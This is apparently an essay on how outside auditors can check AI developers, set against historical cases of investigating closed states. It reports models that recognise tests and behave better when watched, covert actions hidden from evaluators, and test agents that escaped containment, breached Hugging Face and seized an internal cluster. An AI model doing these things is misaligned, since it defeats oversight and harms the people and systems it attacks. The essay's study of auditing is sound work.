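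In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports editing the reasoning that OpenAI's model o3 writes before it acts. When the testers removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, which the model takes and hides, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary black-box test could therefore have made o3 look about twice as well behaved as it was without those passages.

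Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, because the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases for Mythos Preview, while the model mentioned its awareness in 0.8%. When Anthropic has suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehaviour have increased.

Outside evaluators usually cannot run either experiment. Apollo Research wants them to be able, at a minimum, to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune it, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses the model's suspicion that it is being tested in its own tests, it should let outside evaluators do the same.

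Apollo Research works with all the leading developers on tests before release, so it would benefit from these changes. But in January 2026 it declined to give a reassuring verdict on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had found no serious misbehaviour. The models talked so much about being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*.

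The experiments on o3 are a strong reason to let evaluators change what a model believes about its situation. The case for detecting deception from activations is weaker, because Goyal and colleagues' probes did badly on unfamiliar lies. An auditor who suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested can observe its behaviour without needing a lie detector. Suppression may have side effects, though, since the patterns that represent "this is a test" could also contribute to ordinary caution. It would help to suppress some unrelated patterns as well and check that the behaviour changes less.

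### Is the tested model the deployed model?

Even a perfect test doesn't help customers if they get a different model from the one tested. The difference can be innocent, since developers update models, send easy questions to cheaper ones, and compress models to save money. But a dishonest developer could also recognise the auditor's account and give it a better-behaved version. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

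The equivalent for AI is to buy access anonymously and compare the answers with those from the audit. A single difference doesn't show that the models differ, because a model's answers are partly random. The auditor has to send the same prompts many times through both accounts and test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the audited model returns "yes" to one prompt 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. The auditor needs about 390 answers from each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the developer uses the substitute for only a tenth of customers' requests, the gap shrinks to one percentage point and the auditor needs roughly 39,000 answers from each account. Using many different prompts and comparing whole replies instead of yes-or-no answers is far more efficient,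 but rare substitution is still hard to detect.

The method has worked on models with published weights. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 gave detectably different answers. Outsiders do not have the weights of a closed model, so the auditor must compare the public version's answers with those recorded during the audit. A difference shows that something has changed, perhaps only the hidden instructions sent with customers' questions, but does not show whether the new version is less safe. Finding no difference is weak evidence about prompts the auditor did not try.

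Cryptography could give firmer evidence that customers are using the same model the auditor tested. The developer would publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It would then supply a zero-knowledge proof with each reply, which lets anyone check that the committed weights produced that reply from that question. The auditor and the customers would check their proofs against the same code. If the developer had swapped the weights, it could not produce a valid proof.

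The main obstacle is that proving a reply takes far more computation than producing it. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Faster systems have followed, but the gap is still large. A developer could instead prove a random sample of replies, as long as someone else chose the sample after the developer had sent the replies.

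Secure hardware is much cheaper. The processor signs a statement about which software and weights it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature. The customer must trust the chip maker and whoever has the machine. In 2025 researchers extracted the signing keys from several such processors by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to the server's memory. That attack needs physical access, which a developer or its cloud supplier already has.

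Either technique would cover only what the developer includes in it. A proof about the weights does not cover the hidden instructions, the tools that an agent can use, or a filter in front of the model. It also cannot help if the deployed model is exactly the one the auditor tested but behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

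## Documents, official figures and other parties' records

A cryptographic proof can show which model answered a question, but not whether a manager ignored a warning before the company released that model. Organisations tend to record such events, and some of those records become public. Investigators of closed states use leaked files, official publications and foreign partners' records. Outsiders who study AI developers can use the same kinds of sources, and can also benefit from laws that compel disclosure, which investigators of states usually lack.

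### The Xinjiang files

On 24 May 2022, while Bachelet was in China, the researcher Adrian Zenz and a group of news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker had taken from police computers in two counties. The files include photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, speeches by senior officials and instructions to shoot inmates who tried to escape. Zenz calculated from them that Konasheher county had held more than 22,000 people, over 12% of its adults, in camps or prisons in 2017 and 2018.

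A secret order is easy to forge, so the journalists had to rule out forgery. They compared the documents with others known to be genuine, and checked the data cameras embedded in some of the photographs. The BBC also asked Uyghurs living abroad for the names of missing relatives, then searched the files and found several of them with matching personal details. A forger would have struggled to pass this last test because they would not have known which names the relatives would give.

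A genuine document can still be wrong if, for example, a police chief who has to report progress inflates his figures. The leak also covers only two counties. Applying Konasheher's detention rate to all of Xinjiang's Uyghurs and other Turkic minorities gives more than 1.2 million detainees, but Konasheher is in the heavily policed south and may not be typical.

The assessment that Bachelet's office published on 31 August drew on leaked files, 40 interviews, and the Chinese government's own laws, statistics and statements. It found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention, at least from 2017 to 2019, but did not endorse any estimate of how many people were detained. The finding would probably have held even if one of the leaks had been fake.

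### Court exhibits about OpenAI

Documents from a lawsuit are easier to authenticate than leaked ones, because the company hands them over under a court's supervision and will object if its opponent alters them. In January 2026, for instance, extracts from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became public in Elon Musk's case against the company. Brockman wrote in 2017 that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. This is good evidence of what he thought then, because he was writing for himself, years before anyone sued.

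OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts and accusing Musk of quoting selectively. Each side in a lawsuit chooses the passages that help it, but the other side has the full text and a strong motive to expose a misleading quotation. Readers of a leaked Chinese document rarely have that check. The bigger limitation is that Musk's case concerned OpenAI's commitment to being a non-profit, so the exhibits contain a lot about who would own and control the company and much less about how it tested its models.

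A copyright case produced evidence closer to what an audit would collect. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but this would have let the company under examination choose the evidence. The magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers and experts can use the conversations only for the case, so safety researchers cannot study them.

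### What the authorities publish

In August 2018 China told a UN committee that Xinjiang had no re-education centres, but by October it was defending the centres as vocational schools. That month the news agency AFP went through more than a thousand public procurement documents and found that one local department in charge of such centres had ordered 2,768 police batons, 550 electric cattle prods and 1,367 pairs of handcuffs. These documents are convincing because officials wrote them for suppliers, who need to know what to deliver, and probably did not expect foreign journalists to read them.

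Official statistics can be just as revealing. By China's own figures, Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. A falling birth rate can have many causes, so the UN assessment considered it alongside women's accounts of coercion and other official figures. In 2018, Xinjiang recorded 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with about 32 nationally.

AI developers also write for different audiences. They publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in safety tests, and risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. In blog posts and investor documents, they have reason to emphasise how fast they are improving. A reader can check these texts against each other for inconsistent claims.

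Close reading for contradictions works only if the developer knows the truth. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had been off for some users for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026, roughly four months before the disclosure. Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February, while the filters were still off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its assessment of the risk retroactively. Close reading of the February report could not have exposed a contradiction, because the people who wrote it did not know about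 the problem.

Anthropic eventually reported the gap when, as far as outsiders could tell, it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz (2026) reacts mildly positively in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected the company to choose to reveal them. His reaction is on the condition that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst mistakes. Readers of a voluntary report cannot check that condition, and a company that gets credit for admitting medium-sized mistakes still has a strong reason to hide a large one.

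Companies take a bigger legal risk when they sell shares to the public. Under US securities law, investors in Anthropic's 2026 share offering can sue the company if its filing contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission, even if the error was honest. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". In August it had reported that the acceleration was not yet twofold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, but a reader has to notice that distinction to understand what changed.

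Legal liability discourages companies from lying in their filings, but the filings can still omit safety information. Leaving out a fact is unlawful only if it matters to investors, and a skipped safety test may not affect the share price. Companies also protect themselves by listing almost every conceivable risk, so a warning in a filing is weak evidence that the danger is real. A specific statement about something that has already happened deserves more weight.

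### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic has published two figures about its productivity that seem hard to reconcile. In a blog post, it reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But in the April system card for Mythos Preview, it described the acceleration of its overall progress as "well short of" a doubling.

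Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the first figure might imply. Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since researchers also plan experiments, write and talk to colleagues. Kwa therefore used a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by M^β. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With M at 8, AI would be as useful as having every researcher work √8, or about 2.83, times as fast.

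This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, so Kwa tried alternatives. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding, and AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for code to rise eightfold. The time saved would go into other work, and researchers' output would rise 2.75-fold. If code can easily substitute for other work, they would spend most of their time coding. AI would then need to have made coding only about five times as fast, and output would rise 2.91-fold. The output estimate barely changes because the eightfold rise limits the possible combinations of coding speed and time spent coding.

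Other assumptions matter much more. The last two rows of this table apply the simple formula to different inputs:

| Assumption | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| Researchers spent half their time coding, and all code is equally useful | 2.83 times |
| AI speeds up important code much less than routine code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 |
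| Useful code rose only 2.5-fold | 1.58 |
| Researchers spent a third of their time coding | 2.00 |

Kwa took the 1.83 figure from METR's early-2025 programming experiment, which had large uncertainty. He doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase in Anthropic's code per contributor. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to 8 times the old level by the second quarter of 2026. He concludes that the true gain is probably more than twofold, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

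Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Nate Rush thinks a twofold gain is plausible but that Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold and Kwa's argument fails. He also questions which population the figure covers. Kwa acknowledges that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

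Rush's objection is strong because his numbers are not extreme and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing how its researchers spend their time and how much of the new code they use. Without those data, the eightfold figure is good evidence that the gain is substantial, but not that it exceeds any precise threshold.

Kwa's estimate does not show that the system card was wrong, because research progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55. Under that model, a 2.83-fold gain in researcher output would speed up progress only 1.77-fold, and doubling the speed of progress would require a gain of about 3.5-fold. An outsider who divided one of Anthropic's figures by the other would have wrongly concluded that they contradict each other.

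### Trade figures from the other side of the border

North Korea has not published regular trade statistics since the 1960s, so economists reconstruct its trade from other countries' customs records. China's records of imports from North Korea show what North Korea exports to China, which accounts for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade in most years. Economists have to adjust the figures because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, which can make a difference of about 10%. They also have to correct for customs clerks in some countries who confuse the two Koreas. South Korea trades so much more that a few of these mistakes can make North Korea's trade appear to surge.

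Trading partners' records showed how severely sanctions affected North Korea in 2018, when China's reported imports from the country fell by 88%. But a partner can have reasons to hide trade. From 2014 Chinese customs reported almost no crude oil exports to North Korea, although analysts believed oil was still flowing through a pipeline between the two countries. UN sanctions monitors later reported that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, much of it to China in breach of sanctions. They used ship movements, photographs and information from governments to find shipments missing from the customs figures.

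AI developers have partners too, such as cloud suppliers and large customers, but many of them depend on the developer and would be reluctant to embarrass it. An organisation that an AI agent has attacked is a more promising source, because it has its own logs and a reason to find out what happened.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

Hugging Face was the first to detect the July 2026 break-in and the first to disclose it. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems over a weekend, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI gave its own chronology in its technical report in August:

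| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 7 July | | Gets two alerts, finds that agents have taken over an internal software server, and resumes cyber tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Suffers the break-in, then detects and stops it | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Publishes its disclosure | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | | Gets an alert about activity on its own systems |
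| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced the stolen credentials | Realises that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | | Publishes its first statement |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights an exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could have been confident of the connection without the other's records.

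In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. The team got its alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, so readers could not have learned of this delay from the statement alone.

Hugging Face's records supplied other facts missing from OpenAI's original statement, which gave no dates for the attack and no count of the agents' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and traces the two flaws the agents used to get in. It found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. Most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira,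 who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud system, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This detail makes the agents look more cautious than the break-in alone would suggest, so a victim's records can also help the developer.

These records have weaknesses as evidence. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, and it took many of them from the agent's own logs on a third party's machine. It could check these against its platform logs, which is valuable because METR's investigators found false entries in OpenAI's transcripts. It also used an AI model to decipher the attack commands, after commercial models had refused to process them. OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction, so the published version is not wholly independent.

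Hugging Face could not have learned about the warnings inside OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The public learned this only because OpenAI published it in August, when it also admitted that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

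Auditors can use victims' records only when an incident has an outside victim. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI, which might have been just as worrying as the break-in, but most of the evidence was on OpenAI's own machines. Outside evidence is also useless if nobody recognises it. In May, OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials to set up a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face. Hugging Face presumably had some record of this, but no reason to connect it with OpenAI. Developers could help by giving their test agents identifiable network addresses and publishing them, although escaped agents may hide their origin.

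Public agencies may be especially useful partners, because many have to release records on request. Goyal and colleagues mention that OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites. A journalist can use freedom-of-information law to request an agency's logs and correspondence about such an incident, though the agency can withhold details that would help another attacker. Hugging Face, a private company, had no duty to publish nearly as much as it did.

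### What the law can compel

US courts can punish a company that refuses to hand over documents, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. The Federal Trade Commission can demand written answers from a company even if it does not suspect the company of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. All these powers require someone to know roughly what to ask for, whereas a duty to report incidents requires the developer to come forward first.

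California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

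The law therefore does not cover incidents in which nobody has been hurt yet, which would be the most useful as warnings. Even when a developer has to report an incident, outsiders may learn little, because California exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the developers.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model was involved. For OpenAI that would have been 25 July. The duty may not cover an internal prototype that a company never puts on the European market, and OpenAI says such a model did most of the damage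 at Hugging Face. The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse.

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make reporting a national duty. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident whether or not anyone gets hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, though the bill's list of definitions omits the term, and a developer could dispute what it means.

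| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Reporting duty since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

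The bill would also require large developers to publish a redacted version of an annual compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time. This would give auditors a legal right to much of the access METR has had to negotiate. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors aim this clause at laws such as SB 53.

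The bill's prospects are uncertain. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the break-in by pushing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. PYMNTS reports that a narrower proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

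Anthropic's December disclosure made a gap in the FRONTIER Act easier to see. Like SB 53, the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only losing control of a frontier model counts as an incident. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

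## How outside findings compared with the facts once access opened

Court orders and disclosure laws usually reveal only part of an organisation's records. A closed state sometimes opens much more widely when its government falls or an army invades, and people can then compare what outsiders had concluded with what was there. This happened in the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria.

### Soviet refugees and Soviet citizens

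In 1950 and 1951, Harvard researchers paid by the US Air Force interviewed Soviet refugees in West Germany and New York. Brandenberger counts 764 interviews and nearly 10,000 written questionnaires in *A Background Guide to Working with the HPSSS Online*. Most participants were former prisoners of war, forced labourers or Nazi collaborators who had avoided being sent home. The researchers promised them anonymity and made no recordings, so nobody can now check an individual's story.

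The refugees were not typical Soviet citizens. Of the 331 people whose backgrounds the guide describes, about 80% had been arrested or had a relative who had been, and men outnumbered women by almost three to one. Yet only a small minority held thoroughly anti-Soviet views. The refugees generally wanted the state to keep running heavy industry but farming to be private.

Four decades later, pollsters could survey people inside Russia. About 85% wanted heavy industry to stay mainly in state hands in a 1991 survey, while only about a third wanted the same for farming in a 1992 survey. The refugees of 1950 had given much the same combination of answers, even though many of them had reason to hate the government.

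The Soviet Interview Project, which questioned about 2,800 recent emigrants to the United States in the 1980s, seemed to do worse. On a scale from 1 (fully private) to 7 (fully state-run), the emigrants' average answer for heavy industry was 4.5, which suggested weaker support for state control than the 85%. But the scale caused part of the gap. In 1992 researchers in Russia gave a random half of their respondents the seven-point scale and the other half a plain choice, and found that the scale pulled answers towards the middle. Someone who compared the 4.5 directly with the 85% would have blamed the emigrants for a difference that the questionnaire partly caused.

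Comparisons between groups of emigrants held up better than estimates of overall levels of support. Emigrants with more education tended to want less state control of the economy. *Public Opinion Surveys and Political Culture in Post-Soviet Russia* (Fleron, Hahn and Reisinger, 1997) reports that surveys inside Russia likewise found most support for reform among educated, young and urban people. The economist Joseph Berliner, who worked on the Harvard project, similarly thinks that refugees' testimony was an acceptable basis for conclusions about how Soviet society worked, but that the share of refugees who accepted the government's values could not show what share of the population did.

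The later surveys are an imperfect check on the earlier findings. According to Fleron and colleagues, support for democratic values was surprisingly high around 1990 and fell after 1992, perhaps because the economy collapsed or because people were less afraid to speak openly. If opinion could move that much in a few years, a survey from 1991 is only a rough guide to what people thought in 1983, let alone in 1950.

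Outsiders also struggled to measure the Soviet informal economy, which included private trade and work on the side. IQ.HSE, a research news site of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, reports that early estimates ranged from 50 billion to 350 billion roubles a year and that both extremes appear wrong. In *Informal economy activities of Soviet households*, Kim (2003) later used unpublished family budget surveys from the archives to estimate that informal spending made up 23% of household expenditure from 1969 to 1990, with no increase over time. That figure may be too low, since families had reason to hide illegal purchases from government surveyors.

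### Counting the prisoners

Outsiders disagreed even more about how many people Stalin had imprisoned. In *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police*, Wheatcroft (1999) reviews the estimates for the years around 1940. Wheatcroft had himself long argued that the high figures were impossible.

| Estimate | Main basis | People in labour camps |
|---|---|---|
| Dallin and Nicolaevsky | Former prisoners' accounts | 10 million |
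| Conquest | Memoirs and earlier estimates | 8 million |
| Jasny | A captured Soviet economic plan for 1941 | At most 3.5 million |
| Timasheff | Soviet election data | 2 million |
| Archives, January 1941 | The camp administration's records | 1.5 million |

According to the archives, roughly another 500,000 people were in prisons and labour colonies, which held prisoners with shorter sentences, and just under a million were in forced exile.

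The two lowest estimates came from scholars who looked for something the camps must have affected. Prisoners could not vote, so Timasheff used election data to estimate how many people were missing from the electorate. Jasny used the camps' production targets from a captured Soviet plan, which limited how many workers the camps could plausibly have had. Dallin had given Jasny the plan, expecting it to confirm the figure of 10 million.

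For the terror of 1937 and 1938, the best-known estimates came from the historian Robert Conquest. Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov (1993), in *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years*, compared them with police records that had just become available:

| | Conquest | Archives | Conquest's figure is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7 to 8 million | At most about 2.5 million | About 3 |
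| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 | 1.5 |
| Deaths in the camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 | 12 |
| Camp population, 1952 | 12 million | 2.5 million | 5 |

Conquest's estimate of deaths in the camps was so far off because he multiplied one uncertain number by another. He started with 7 million arrests, subtracted a million executions, and applied one former prisoner's estimate that about a third of prisoners died in their first year. That gave 2 million deaths. The prisoner may have been right about his own camp, but he could not have known the rate for the whole country.

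The estimate of executions was much closer, partly by luck. Memoirs suggested that about 10% of arrests ended in execution, which would mean 700,000 deaths from 7 million arrests. Conquest weighed this against other sources and settled on a million. The archives show that about 27% of the 2.5 million arrests ended in execution. Conquest's number of arrests was nearly three times too high, but the memoirs' execution rate was nearly three times too low, so the two errors almost cancelled.

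Some outsiders made the opposite mistake and estimated too low. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gulag Accounts* records that the political scientist Jerry Hough put deaths in the purge of 1937–39 at between 75,000 and 200,000. Police records show more than three times his upper figure in executions alone.

Former prisoners also gave a skewed impression of who was in the camps. Most memoirs came from political prisoners or people close to them, but only about a third of camp inmates in 1939 were there for "counterrevolutionary" offences. Weighting the memoirs, as scholars later weighted surveys of North Korean refugees, might have corrected some of this skew, but nobody outside knew the true proportions.

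### Could anyone trust the archives?

The secret police compiled these records and had reasons to falsify them. Conquest (1997) pointed out in *Victims of Stalinism* that one official report listed a total of 4,464 executions for 1939 and 1940, although the police shot about 25,700 people in the spring of 1940 in the Katyn massacre and related killings. He also doubted that everyone the camps recorded as "freed" had gone home.

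He was right to doubt it. Ellman (2002) found in *Soviet Repression Statistics* that camp commanders routinely released prisoners who were about to die, to save food and improve the camp's mortality figures. In 1943 the head of the camp system forbade his staff to count deaths after release.

Ellman then calculated how much this could matter. The records show 644,000 releases in 1937 and 1938. If everyone released had died from their treatment by the end of 1938, and the other police figures were also somewhat too low, total deaths from repression in those two years would be about 1.7 million. Even this extreme assumption gives a total below the 2 to 3 million that Conquest still defended. Ellman thinks at least three-quarters of those released probably survived, which gives a range of 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths.

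The archives therefore contain errors that matter, but the errors are too small to support the high estimates. Conquest conceded that his figures for Kolyma, a group of camps in the far north-east, had been too high. He also replied, fairly, that sceptics who put Stalin's killings in the thousands had been further off than he was. Ellman considers testimony valuable for understanding what happened to people but unreliable for counting them, and he credits Conquest with describing the horrors accurately.

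Before the archives opened, scholars on both sides predicted that the documents would prove them right, and afterwards both sides said the documents had done so. The two sides had not agreed in advance on what evidence would show that either was wrong.

### Iraq's missing weapons

American intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, then overestimated them. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq did have such a programme, and that it was far more advanced than any agency had realised. In October 2002, almost four years after UN inspectors had left the country, the agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons, and probably had chemical weapons,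 perhaps as much as 500 tonnes.

After the United States invaded in March 2003, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, no mobile factories and no substantial chemical stockpile. Troops found several thousand chemical shells and warheads over the following years, but Iraq had made them before 1991. The agencies had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the UN allowed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into the failure, says this was about the only thing they got right.

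#### One source that looked like many

Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons factories came from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. CIA analysts relied on these reports, but the CIA never had access to him. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

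Analysts received each report as a separate document, often with new details, so the evidence seemed to grow. The president's daily intelligence briefing, a set of short articles, made this worse. The WMD Commission found that a steady run of articles on one topic made a claim seem confirmed even when they all came from the same source. Sorting the reports by original witness instead of by date would have shown how few witnesses there were.

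In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the UN Security Council and said that four people had described the mobile factories. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA relied mainly on one of them, Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified another of the four, a defector, as a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so other people kept using it. Some intelligence officers also had serious doubts about Curveball by then, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

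#### A better witness

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, was in a much better position to know because he had run Iraq's weapons programmes. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its banned missiles but had kept designs and documents. After he left, Iraq handed over a huge quantity of papers and admitted to more of its past work on biological weapons.

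American officials later cited his defection as proof that Iraq had hidden its programmes from inspectors. They seldom mentioned that he had also said the weapons were gone, a claim Newsweek reported only weeks before the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group's findings largely supported his account.

There were reasons to doubt Kamel at the time, since he had spent years deceiving inspectors and might have wanted to protect a programme he hoped to run again. But he had been in charge of the weapons, and he was willing to reveal embarrassing facts about them. Officials who believed what he said about the concealment should at least have explained why they doubted his account of the destruction.

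#### Obstruction and ambiguous evidence

Iraq had lied to inspectors and blocked them for years, so it was reasonable to suspect it of hiding weapons. The WMD Commission accepted this but found that the suspicion gradually became a presumption. Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign of successful concealment.

Most agencies thought Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed this explanation as a cover story. By that reasoning, Iraq's denial confirmed the centrifuge theory, just as an admission would have. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

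Satellite images did little to prevent this kind of reasoning. In 2002 analysts saw tanker trucks at Iraqi munitions depots and took them for decontamination vehicles, a possible sign that workers were moving chemical weapons. But similar trucks carry water for fighting fires. American satellites had also begun to photograph the sites more often, so analysts may have seen more activity only because they had more pictures.

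Saddam Hussein had reasons to obstruct inspectors besides hiding weapons. He wanted Iran to think he might still have them, and he worried that inspectors would gather information about his security. He would probably have obstructed them with or without a stockpile, so the obstruction was weak evidence of whether he had one.

Inspectors with access did better. UN teams returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003, after about three months on the ground, the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that it could find no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

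The WMD Commission doubts that even an extraordinary effort from outside would have established whether Saddam had ended his weapons programmes, because only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to end them. It blames the intelligence agencies less for being wrong than for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had.

### Syria's prisons

The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria began its work in 2011, but its investigators could not work inside the country until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. From outside, they conducted more than 2,000 interviews about detention by the government and its allies. The commission's *Web of Agony* (2025) analyses the 1,577 interviews completed by the end of 2020. In these, 474 people said they had been tortured in detention, and 595 had witnessed torture or credibly reported it. The commission also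 interviewed former officials, who explained how the intelligence agencies worked. It listed dozens of branches, prisons and military hospitals where it had documented abuse.

The commission sought out people with something to report, so the percentages in this dataset do not show how common torture was among all detainees. But the accounts covered every year from 2011 to 2020 and many different places, which makes it very unlikely that just a few rogue guards were responsible for the abuse.

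A second UN body, which collects evidence for prosecutions, published its outside findings days before the government fell, so it could not have adjusted them to match what people found when the prisons opened. Its report described systematic torture at over 100 detention facilities, based on more than 300 witness interviews, forensic medical evidence and the government's own documents (UN Geneva, 2024).

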